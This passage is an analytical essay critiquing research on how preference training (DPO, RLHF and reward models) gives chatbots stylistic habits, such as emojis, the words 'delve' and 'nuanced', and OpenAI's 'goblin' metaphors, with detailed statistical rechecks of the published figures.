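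When they read the new answers, Huang and Goyal noticed more emojis and other symbols. To confirm this, they listed the ten tokens whose mean share per response had increased most. They classify five of the ten as emoji tokens and most of the others as marks of style, such as the double asterisk and the single asterisk, which makes bullet points. For the training data, they made a second top ten, ranking tokens by the increase from dispreferred to preferred responses. They report that this list includes "the same emoji token", 0x0A, and both kinds of asterisk, and they conclude that the model learned these features from the training set.

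### The byte 0x0A is a line break

The token 0x0A represents a line break, not an emoji. LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits any character without its own token into bytes and prints each byte as a hexadecimal number in angle brackets. Huang and Goyal counted every token in angle brackets as an emoji token. But hexadecimal 0A is 10, the code for a line break, and the tokenizer uses this token for ordinary line breaks.

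The byte also can't be part of an emoji. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, reserves the values 0 to 127 for basic characters such as unaccented letters, digits and line breaks. Every other character consists of bytes of 128 or more. The emoji 😊, for example, is F0 9F 98 8A in hexadecimal.

The only emoji token that Huang and Goyal name on both sides of the match is therefore a line break. The remaining match is in layout, since line breaks, bold and bullet points all became more common in the outputs and were more common in the preferred responses. A model that starts to write bulleted lists with bold labels will produce more of all three, so they are not three independent confirmations.

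The model probably used more emojis after training. Huang and Goyal saw them in the answers, and four of the top ten tokens are byte tokens, even leaving out the line break. But those four could all come from one kind of emoji, because each 😊 adds one to the counts of four different tokens. The top ten therefore gives little idea of how many kinds of emoji became more common.

The main evidence that the emojis came from the training data no longer holds. Huang and Goyal also write that the preferred responses contain more emojis. This may well be true, but a top-ten list is a poor way to check. Ranking by difference favours common tokens, so line breaks and asterisks could easily push emojis off the list for the training data. A better test would be to count how many Gemma answers and how many Mistral answers contain at least one emoji.

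When the model's answers get shorter, the line breaks and emojis it already used make up a larger share of the text. Shortening alone cannot add emojis where there were none, so counting emojis per answer would show whether the model has started using them or was already using them in longer answers. The drop in characters also doesn't translate directly into tokens, because 😊 is one character but four tokens.

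Both lists favour common tokens, so they would probably overlap somewhat even if the pairs had taught the model nothing about layout. Huang and Goyal also trained LLaMA-2 on several other sets of pairs, which they could use for a placebo comparison. They could check whether the output shift from the Gemma–Mistral pairs fits the data gap in those pairs better than the gaps in the other sets.

### The same answers with different labels

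One of those other sets comes close to isolating the effect of the preference labels. It contains the same Gemma and Mistral answers, but its labels come from a reward model called ArmoRM. ArmoRM labelled Gemma's answer as preferred in roughly 70 per cent of the pairs, so the two sets differ only in the labels of the remaining 30 per cent.

| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Average length |
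|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.57 | 10.43 | 8.90 | 1,502 |
| Gemma always preferred | 13.26 | 8.99 | 6.68 | 1,166 |
| ArmoRM chose the label | 14.13 | 11.51 | 10.55 | 1,511 |

With ArmoRM's labels, the answers did not get shorter, and all three win rates rose. The pairs contained the same text in both training runs, so the difference in length must come from the labels, apart from chance variation between the runs.

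As a rough calculation, suppose Gemma uses a token more often than Mistral, and ArmoRM's choices don't depend on that token. The gap then keeps its sign in 70 per cent of the pairs and is reversed in 30 per cent, which leaves 0.7 − 0.3, or 40 per cent, of the original data gap. If the output shift were proportional to the gap, the answers would have become about 134 characters shorter instead of 336. They became 9 characters longer, so either the effect is not proportional or ArmoRM tended to choose Mistral's answer when it was the longer one. Huang and Goyal could run the same comparison for emojis by counting them in the outputs of both trained models.

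Even that would not isolate the emojis, because changing a label reverses every difference between the two answers. When Gemma's answer is always the preferred one, statistical adjustment cannot isolate them either, because the label only records which model wrote the answer. A regression on emojis, line breaks and length would only show which features distinguish Gemma from Mistral. To find out whether the emojis in the data caused the emojis in the outputs, Huang and Goyal would have had to remove them from both answers in each pair and train again. They did not do this for any token in either study.

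The paper's results for a second model, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, are inconsistent. In the main results, its length-controlled win rate fell from 14.15 to 10.31 per cent after training on pairs in which Gemma's answer was always preferred over Mistral's. The appendix gives 17.79 per cent for that data set, and lists 10.31 for one in which Gemma's answers were preferred over those of a Llama 3 model. If the appendix is right, the length-controlled rate rose and the raw rate fell for both fine-tuned models.

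### A maths model with more digits

The second pilot study used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions. These solutions were the preferred responses, and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's own solutions were the dispreferred ones. Huang and Goyal trained the model for five passes over 6,725 problems. Its accuracy on the 1,319 test problems fell from 23.88 to 18.20 per cent, a drop too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems.

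The trained model tended to repeat sentences full of meaningless calculations. A token count showed that it wrote more digits, and that digits were also more common in the human solutions than in its own. Huang and Goyal infer that it learned to produce digits instead of correct answers. Both counts are consistent with this inference, but both have other possible explanations.

The gap between the two sources in the data may partly reflect how much prose surrounds the arithmetic. A chatbot often restates the question and explains each step, while a person writing solutions for a data set may write little more than the sums. Fifteen digits make up 25 per cent of a 60-token solution but 10 per cent of a 150-token one, so the shares can differ widely even when both writers use the same number of digits.

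GSM8K's published solutions also contain annotations that let a model pass arithmetic to a calculator, such as `6*4 = <<6*4=24>>24 eggs`. LLaMA-2's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, and the annotation in this example doubles the number of digits from four to eight. Huang and Goyal do not mention removing the annotations. If the annotations remained, part of the data gap comes from the file format and has little to do with how people explain arithmetic. Searching the preferred responses for double angle brackets would show whether the annotations were left in, and searching the model's outputs would show whether it had copied the format.

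Repetition in a model's answers can distort measurements of how often it uses digits. Suppose each of five answers has 200 tokens, 20 of which are digits. After training, four of the answers are unchanged, but the fifth gets stuck and adds 800 tokens of repeated sums, 320 of them digits. The average share of digits per answer rises from 10 to 14.8 per cent, and the share across all tokens rises from 10 to 23.3 per cent. It would be misleading to say that the model had learned to use more digits, since it had acquired a tendency to get stuck. Counting digits only up to the point where an answer begins to repeat itself would show whether anything else had changed.

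DPO could also have produced such loops without the data gap, because it can make both responses less likely and other text more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that the preferred response can lose probability even with one prompt and two single-token responses. Tracking the log-probability of the human solutions during training would show whether this happened in the maths study.

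### Letting a language model name the differences

Huang and Goyal took the two studies as a warning that pairs with many incidental differences teach the wrong things. They therefore proposed a score for preference pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM}(y^+, y^-) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

The numerator depends on $r_\Delta$, which is how much higher a reward model scores the preferred response than the dispreferred one. In the denominator, $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair gets a high score if the preferred response is much better than the dispreferred one but otherwise similar to it.

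For LLaMA-2, pairs made from the model's own answers had an average DCRM about ten times that of the Gemma–Mistral pairs with fixed labels. Across the data sets tested, the correlation between DCRM and improvement was 0.59 for the length-controlled win rate, 0.49 for Arena-Hard, and only 0.20 for MT-Bench, a test with longer conversations. DCRM measures how much two responses differ but not in which tokens, so a reader cannot tell from a low score which habit a model will pick up.

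To see which differences the model picked up, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini compare responses and name the three features in which they differed most. It could choose from 11 features that the training was meant to improve, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and 21 that were irrelevant to that aim, such as tone and humour. It compared 200 training pairs and 200 pairs of answers with one from before training and one from after. Huang and Goyal hid which response was which and repeated each comparison with the responses in the opposite order.

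The features named for the training pairs and for the outputs had similar, though far from identical, distributions. Huang and Goyal measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It was 0.21 for the relevant features and 0.13 for the irrelevant ones. For comparison, assuming natural logarithms, the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads three times in four is about 0.13.

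This check covers much more than emojis and asterisks, and it can detect differences that don't show up in any single token. However, it used LLaMA-2 trained on pairs of its own answers, so it doesn't test the explanation of either pilot study. It also lacks a baseline. GPT-4o-mini may list helpfulness, verbosity and tone for almost any two chatbot answers. If so, the distributions would be similar even if the training pairs came from an unrelated data set.

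Huang and Goyal's figures only loosely fit their conclusion that what a model learns is proportional to what is in the pairs. When Gemma's answer was always preferred, 36.33 per cent of the differences in the training pairs were desired, meaning that the preferred response was better on a relevant feature. With ArmoRM's labels, 39.92 per cent were. Among the differences between LLaMA-2's answers before and after training, 18.83 per cent were desired in the first case and 28.66 per cent in the second. A gap of less than 4 percentage points in the data thus went with a gap of almost 10 in the outputs.

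### Weak models of fixed rank

Choosing the preferred answer in every pair by its source alone does not always harm the model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) collected answers from two small models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 8B from before its preference training, improved after they trained it on about 265,000 of these pairs with DPO.

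The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with training. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which had answers from much larger models and used GPT-4o as the judge, led to a score of 63.0. The small model that wrote the preferred answers scores only 57.5, so the trained model did more than imitate them. The trained model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.0 to 83.4 per cent, whereas Huang and Goyal's model had got worse on that benchmark.

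The difference may arise because models from the same family share many stylistic habits. Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs and found no one way in which the larger model's answers were always better. Some were correct where the smaller model's were wrong, some gave more detail, and some showed the reasoning before the answer. If the two models also use emojis and bold text about equally often, DPO should change the frequency of either very little. Gemma and Mistral come from different companies, so their styles probably differ more consistently.

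The quality of the labels may matter too. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the rule that the larger model's answer is better in 80.5 per cent of them, whereas ArmoRM scored Gemma's answer above Mistral's in only about 70 per cent. The two experiments also used different models, prompts and benchmarks. A cleaner test would be to train one model twice on the same preferred answers, with the dispreferred answers coming from a weaker model of the same family as the preferred ones in the first run, and from an equally weak model of another family in the second.

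Geng and colleagues did not match individual tokens in the data with tokens in the outputs. They did publish the average length of the responses in tokens, and the number of distinct pairs of adjacent tokens, which is a rough measure of how varied the text is:

| Preference data | Length, preferred | Length, dispreferred | Distinct token pairs, preferred | Distinct token pairs, dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
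| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 779 | 1,041 | 6.86 million | 5.88 million |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 777 | 1,318 | 5.11 million | 4.63 million |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 709 | 777 | 6.64 million | 5.11 million |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 444 | 441 | 10.98 million | 10.87 million |

In all three sets from small models, the dispreferred answers are longer but less varied. In the set that worked best, the preferred answers are 9 per cent shorter, yet contain 30 per cent more distinct token pairs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the weakest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Such loops would distort a data gap just as they distort an output shift. A word repeated in a loop would look strongly dispreferred, and most other words slightly preferred, because the loop takes up so much of the dispreferred text.

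The original Tülu 3 data have almost no gap in length or variety but produced nearly the same average score as the best set of small-model pairs. Such totals therefore poorly predict how much a model will improve, and they cannot show which tokens it will use more often. But a consistent difference in a single kind of formatting can change a model's habits, as Geng and colleagues found when they put different numbers of bold headings in the two responses.

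Pairs of fixed rank can also pass on unwanted differences. After training on the Qwen pairs, Tülu resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) less often, and its average score on three tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, and Geng and colleagues think Tülu learned this weakness from the pairs. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible.

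A better preferred response does not guarantee an improvement either. Geng and colleagues paired answers from the largest Qwen model, which has 72 billion parameters, with answers from the 32-billion or 14-billion version, and the model trained on these pairs ended up worse than it started. Both responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both are much better than what the model could write itself.

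Studies also disagree somewhat about how much the dispreferred responses matter. Geng and colleagues found that once the preferred answers are about as good as the trained model's own, improving them further helps little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and that the quality of the dispreferred ones may have a relatively limited effect. If this also holds for style, comparing the preferred responses with the model's own answers from before training would predict a new habit better than the data gap, which is the difference between the preferred and dispreferred responses. In the maths study the two comparisons are identical, because the model wrote the dispreferred solutions itself. In the chat study they could differ considerably. If Gemma uses more emojis than Mistral but fewer than LLaMA-2 already did, the data gap predicts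 that LLaMA-2 will use more of them after training, while the comparison with its own earlier answers predicts that it will use fewer.

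## "Nuanced" and "delve": comparing Llama before and after assistant training

Huang and Goyal built their own preference pairs, so they could count tokens in both the training data and the outputs. Outsiders cannot do this for ChatGPT or Meta's Llama assistants because the companies do not release their preference data. Researchers studying the words chatbots are best known for overusing have therefore relied on outputs, and have used paid volunteers in place of the people whose judgements trained the models.

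### The puzzle of "delve"

In early 2024, people on social media pointed out that "delve" was appearing unusually often in scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for other words whose use had risen, searching 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. They selected the 50 with the largest percentage increases, excluding words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts for 10,000 papers from 2020, and kept those of the 50 words that it used significantly more often than the scientists had.

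This left 21 words. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million (opm), "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19, and "intricate" from 6.22 to 44.22. The change also appears in speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts, in which "delve" and similar words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

Scientists' use of ChatGPT explains why the words spread, but not why ChatGPT favours them. Juzek and Ward found no sign that it had simply copied their frequency from its early training text. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 3.2 in a collection of preprint abstracts and 0.5 on Wikipedia. Another theory is that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word was supposedly more common, but a corpus of the world's varieties of English did not support this theory.

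Models also differ in which words they overuse. When GPT-4o-mini wrote abstracts from the same summaries, "delves" fell to 23 opm, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward caution that their method may explain part of the change, because ChatGPT-3.5 had written the summaries.

Juzek and Ward suspected human feedback and tested the idea in two ways. First, they measured how predictable abstracts were for the base and chat versions of Llama 2. Per-word entropy, their measure of a model's "surprise", fell from 1.62 in the base version to 1.05 in the chat version for human abstracts, and from 1.63 to 0.89 for ChatGPT's. The extra drop for ChatGPT's abstracts was smaller in Llama 3 and 3.1. As they acknowledge, this extra drop could come from any feature of chatbot prose, since the 21 words make up only a small part of an abstract.

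They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had come to associate it with ChatGPT.

The paper concludes from the Llama comparison that fine-tuning and RLHF "might be important contributors". In Florida State University's article about the research, *Why Does ChatGPT ‘Delve’ So Much?*, Ward mentions only human preference data. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says Juzek and Ward concluded that preference tuning is the most likely origin of the words. The 2024 results do not support a claim that strong, but Juzek and Ward came close to making it after their next study.

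### Nearly ten thousand half-abstracts

In August 2025, Juzek and Ward compared the vocabulary of two versions of Llama 3.2-3B: Base, which was trained only to predict text, and Instruct, which also went through assistant training (for Llama 3, this includes DPO). They took 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, dropped those with fewer than 40 words and split the remaining 9,853 in half. They then gave both versions the first halves and asked them to continue the article.

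GPT-4o then removed repeated passages and remarks such as "Certainly, here is". Another program tagged each word with its part of speech and dictionary form. Juzek and Ward used a chi-square test to find words whose frequency differed significantly between the two versions, and ranked them by percentage increase. The adjective "nuanced" came first, rising from 0.6 to 51.4 opm, an increase of 8,342 per cent.

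Base may have used a word too little, so a rise from Base to Instruct does not necessarily mean that Instruct overuses it. Juzek and Ward therefore also compared Instruct with the real second halves of the abstracts. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did. The list of words that rose from Base to Instruct included 28 of 32 that earlier research had identified as typical of chatbots.

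This is good evidence that assistant training made Llama overuse many words, but the percentages overstate how much. Instruct used the verb "underscore" at 125 opm, about 29 times as often as Base. In the 2020 PubMed data, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" together occur at 14.6 opm, so Instruct's rate is between eight and nine times that figure. Much of the apparent rise therefore comes from Base using the word less than scientists do.

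### Percentages built on single occurrences

Juzek and Ward print rates instead of counts for their top 19 words. The Base rates are all multiples of about 0.61 opm, however, so it is easy to work out the counts:

| Word | Count, Base | Count, Instruct | Increase | Difference in opm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 1 | 91 | 8,343% | 51 |
| firstly | 4 | 211 | 4,794% | 117 |
| underscore (verb) | 7 | 221 | 2,829% | 121 |
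| radar | 1 | 29 | 2,591% | 16 |
| theanine | 1 | 19 | 1,663% | 10 |
| secondly | 10 | 183 | 1,598% | 97 |

These counts imply about 1.6 million tokens from Base and 1.8 million from Instruct, fewer than the 2.3 and 2.2 million words the paper reports. The difference may come from the cleaning or from what the tagging program counted as a word.

Fourteen of the 19 words have a Base rate of 0.6 opm, or one occurrence. If Base had produced "nuanced" twice, the increase would have been about 4,100 per cent. Even if every word were an independent draw, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 15 to 3,400. "Nuanced" clearly became much more common, but the data are too limited to tell whether it became 20 times or 1,000 times as common.

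Ranking by percentage increase favours words that were rare to begin with, though the increase is undefined for words that Base never used. If the 19 words were ranked by the difference in opm instead, "underscore" would come first, followed by "firstly" and "secondly".

Some of the words have little to do with style. Juzek and Ward traced the rise of "radar" to several abstracts about radar. Instruct stayed on that subject when it continued them, while Base did not. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, probably has a similar explanation. Juzek's later rule, which ignores words that appear fewer than 20 times in machine-generated text, would remove "theanine" and seven other words from the list but keep "radar".

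Other entries are tagging errors. The second-largest rise is for "nuance" as a verb, which is almost certainly "nuanced" mislabeled. The list also includes "vocabulary" as an adjective and "multifacete", a verb that doesn't exist. These errors add false entries and also split the evidence for a real habit, since the two entries for "nuanced" combine to 160 occurrences against 2.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) followed up with six model families in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They call plain relative frequencies "fragile" because a few documents can distort them. They used 42,000 abstracts and a larger tagging model, and recorded only whether a word appeared in a 50-token window of each continuation. They also ranked words by difference instead of ratio. "Nuanced" is no longer in the top 20, which starts with "to", "these" and "this"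 and has "furthermore" in fifth place.

The follow-up also shows that a base model is an imperfect baseline. Juzek and colleagues found that base models overuse "result", "that" and forms of "be". The assistant version was closer to human writing in five of the six families when the whole vocabulary was counted, but the base version was closer in four when only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted.

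### Asking people which abstract they prefer

If human feedback taught Llama these words, people should prefer texts that contain them. To test this, Juzek and Ward gave each word $w$ a score based on its increase from Base to Instruct:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{\text{opm}_{\text{Instruct}}(w) - \text{opm}_{\text{Base}}(w)}{\text{opm}_{\text{Base}}(w)} \times 100\right)$$

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. The researchers took 50 abstracts, had GPT-4o reduce each to keywords, and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They discarded texts shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any that contained one of the 21 words from their 2024 study. This left 8,710 of the 25,000 texts. For each original abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences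 in score.

The high-scoring texts averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7. A single "nuanced" is worth 8.3 points, more than the average high-scoring text. If Base had used "nuanced" twice, the word would have been worth about 4.1. The choice of texts thus depended heavily on the least reliable percentages in the word list. Juzek and Ward avoided a known prejudice against "delve" by excluding the 21 words, but the experiment therefore provides no evidence about "delve", "intricate" or "underscore".

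The 400 recruits came from countries where many of the people who rate chatbot answers live. Of the recruits, 90 per cent were in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each was to judge 20 of the pairs. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants (46.8 per cent), 158 of whom had failed attention checks hidden in the text. This left 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair. Participants chose the high-scoring text over the low-scoring one in 52.4 per cent of cases.

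Excluding careless participants is normal practice, but here it makes the theory harder to test. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. They excluded the fastest readers, who are presumably the most likely to do this. The true effect among hurried, badly paid raters could be larger than the 52.4 per cent figure indicates, or smaller if such people mostly click at random.

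The statistical case is also weaker than the paper claims. A chi-square test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from about 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2. That z-score compares the estimate with zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose the high-scoring text, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5, an even split. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. Chance alone would produce a deviation at least this large about one time in eight.

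Participants chose the high-scoring text only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. These averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and say that it needs more data. They suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" had before. But if public discussion of chatbots has changed people's tastes, an experiment in 2025 cannot show what raters liked when Meta collected its preference data.

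The texts in a pair also differ in more than the scored words. Llama wrote each one separately, so the high-scoring text may have clearer sentences or more detail. Juzek and Ward looked for such patterns and found none, but concede that they can't rule them out. A cleaner test would be to replace "nuanced" with a plainer word in one abstract and leave the rest unchanged.

### Can a slight preference produce a large rise?

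A preference of only 52.4 per cent could still explain a rise of more than 8,000 per cent, because the first figure is how often people choose a text and the second is the growth of a word that started out extremely rare. Even after its rise, "nuanced" as an adjective appeared in fewer than one in 100 of Instruct's continuations.

The formulas behind DPO can be used to roughly convert a preference rate into a change in word use. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 52.4 per cent corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. The best model under that reward raises the odds of the preferred text over the other by a factor of $e^{0.096/\beta}$, which is about 2.6 when $\beta = 0.1$. If a single rare word were responsible for the whole preference, its use would increase by about 160 per cent.

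Making the word 84 times as common, as happened with "nuanced", would take a preference of about 61 per cent at the same $\beta$. A preference of 52.4 per cent would be enough if $\beta$ were about 0.02, or if the developers repeated the training four or five times, each time starting from the model they had just produced. So a weak preference could in principle lead to a very large rise, but whether it did in Llama also depends on the training data and settings.

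However, participants chose the texts containing "nuanced" only 46.6 per cent of the time. If the word itself caused this, the same calculation with $\beta = 0.1$ predicts that its use would fall to about a quarter of the original rate. The experiment offers some support for the idea that raters like chatbot vocabulary in general, but it does not explain "nuanced", the word at the top of the list.

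"Nuanced" could also have been more common in Meta's preferred responses because a different model had written most of them, as in Huang and Goyal's pairs, and not because raters liked the word. The experiment cannot detect this, because the same model wrote both texts in each of its pairs.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

Even a strong preference for these words would not prove that Llama learned them from preference training. To isolate the effect of DPO, Juzek and Ward would have needed a reference model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not DPO, and Base had gone through neither.

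They acknowledge that the two versions also differ in SFT, in training to use software tools and in safety measures. They argue that none of these is known to cause word overuse, so human feedback is the most plausible explanation. For SFT, they cite their own supplementary materials. But SFT could easily cause overuse if an earlier chatbot wrote the example answers, because the model would then learn to overuse the same words as that chatbot.

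A later measure from the same research group does not solve the problem. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, compare how common a word is in human text ($H$), in the base model's output ($B$) and in the assistant's output ($I$). The score for each word is

$$\min(I - H,\; I - B) - \max(0,\; B - H)$$

If a word appears in 10 per cent of human windows, 12 per cent of the base model's and 20 per cent of the assistant's, its score is the assistant's increase over the base model (0.08) minus the base model's increase over human text (0.02), or 0.06. The subtraction lowers the score of words that the base model already overused. Across the vocabulary, the assistant version had a higher combined score than the base version in all six families, by a factor of 1.19 for Llama 3.1 to 1.73 for Falcon 3.

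Triangulated Preference Shift cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimisation, as Ming and colleagues state in their limitations. They use "preference learning stage" more broadly than the measure's name suggests, for the training after pre-training that is intended to align a model with human expectations.

Public checkpoints, copies of a model saved after each stage of training, make it possible to separate the two. The Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo and Tülu models. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked OLMo 3.1 32B to "pick a word" about 200 times at each stage. The base model never answered "serendipity", the most common answer among 105 chatbots. After SFT, it gave that answer 14 per cent of the time. DPO reduced the figure to 7 per cent, and reinforcement learning to 2 per cent.

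The model therefore picked up "serendipity" during SFT and used it less after preference training. The word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of those, a simulated random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, though Parikh treats the link between these examples and the model's answer as a correlation. Two smaller models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, did not give that answer at any stage.

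Parikh also asked for one-word examples of 95 categories, such as trees and tools. Across these and "pick a word", the share of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers that matched the chatbots' most common answer rose from 23 to 54 per cent after SFT, and to 58 per cent after DPO. Part of the first increase comes from learning to answer questions at all. Base models already tended to rank the popular answers highly, so SFT may have brought out an existing preference.

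*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds a larger role for DPO. It compares OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 and finds that preference training makes their answers more similar to each other, including in wording. The average distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO. In contrast, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that different answers to the same question become much alike after SFT, with only modest changes later.

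The balance may also depend on the size of the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how far each stage narrows the range of likely continuations when OLMo-2 writes stories. In the model with 7 billion parameters, SFT reduced that range by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. With 13 billion parameters, SFT reduced it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent.

These results weaken the assumption that SFT has little effect on word choice, but they come from one-word answers and measures of variety, which are poor substitutes for counting "nuanced" in scientific prose. Open models also don't share every habit of commercial chatbots. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies a Mandarin construction that commercial models use between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. Ten of 12 open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times, so those models are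 of little use for finding out where the habit came from.

OLMo-2 7B is more promising for scientific English. Ming and colleagues included it among the six models they tested, and its combined score rose by a factor of 1.42 from base to assistant. Researchers could give the same half-abstracts to its base, SFT and DPO checkpoints and count the words after each stage. They could then look up those words in the SFT answers and in the preferred and rejected answers used for DPO. Juzek and colleagues suggest examining OLMo's public training data in this way.

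Some developers already make such comparisons internally. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on training chatbots for a commercial product, describes tracking response length, emojis and stock phrases in preferred and dispreferred responses, and in the model's outputs after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. If "nuanced" had already reached its high rate in OLMo after SFT, raters' preferences in the DPO data could not have caused the rise. If the word became more frequent only after DPO and was more common in the preferred responses, Juzek and Ward's explanation would be much stronger, though ruling out a confounder would still require retraining without the word.

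## "Goblin": tracing a word to a reward signal at OpenAI

Unlike Juzek and Ward, a developer can examine every version of its model, the reward scores and the training examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes an investigation that used all three. Over several releases, ChatGPT had started putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, and OpenAI traced this to a reward it had designed to encourage a "nerdy" style. The explanation is plausible, but the published evidence supports some of its steps much better than others.

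### A rise after GPT-5.1

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company began to check the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT after the launch, and "gremlin" 52 per cent.

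As with the huge percentage for "nuanced", these figures are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which OpenAI does not give. A rise from 4 to 11 goblins per million answers is the same 175 per cent increase as a rise from 4 to 11 per thousand, but hardly anyone would notice the first, while regular users would often see the second. ChatGPT has so many users that sampling error is unlikely to matter much. A bigger problem is that people may have asked about different things before and after the launch. For example, a popular new fantasy game could raise the count without any change in the model. Giving the same prompts to the old and new models would rule this out, but OpenAI does not report doing so at this stage.

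The habit may also be older than GPT-5.1, as OpenAI acknowledges. On a language blog, Ace Linguist (2026) reports finding "gremlin" in a chat with GPT-4o from 23 November 2024, and then often in March and April 2025. One person's archive is weak evidence of a trend. Still, a reward can only strengthen a word that the model already produces occasionally, so it could explain why "goblin" became more common but not why the model used the word in the first place.

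### Two-thirds of the goblins in 2.5 per cent of the answers

The first figures did not alarm OpenAI. Mentions of "goblin" rose more with GPT-5.4, and Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again, this time splitting the mentions by "personality", a ChatGPT setting that lets users choose a style. Each personality has its own system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt for the Nerdy personality told the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

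Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread mentions of goblins more evenly, which is a good reason to doubt that the model was simply reflecting such a trend. Two other explanations remain. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games, and a model instructed to be playful may mention goblins even if it was never rewarded for doing so. OpenAI accepts that the prompt "partially explained" the mentions.

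One of OpenAI's charts suggests that the prompt was only a small part of the explanation. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the values for GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

Mentions thus became about 40 times as common under Nerdy and 1.64 times as common under Default. If the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and the rest of ChatGPT changed about as much as Default did, the gap under GPT-5.2 would have been only about threefold (78 × 1.64/40). Unless OpenAI rewrote the Nerdy prompt in the meantime, or its users changed a great deal, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins far more often under the same instructions, which suggests that something in its training caused the increase.

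### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each task. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out among those used to score the answers. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

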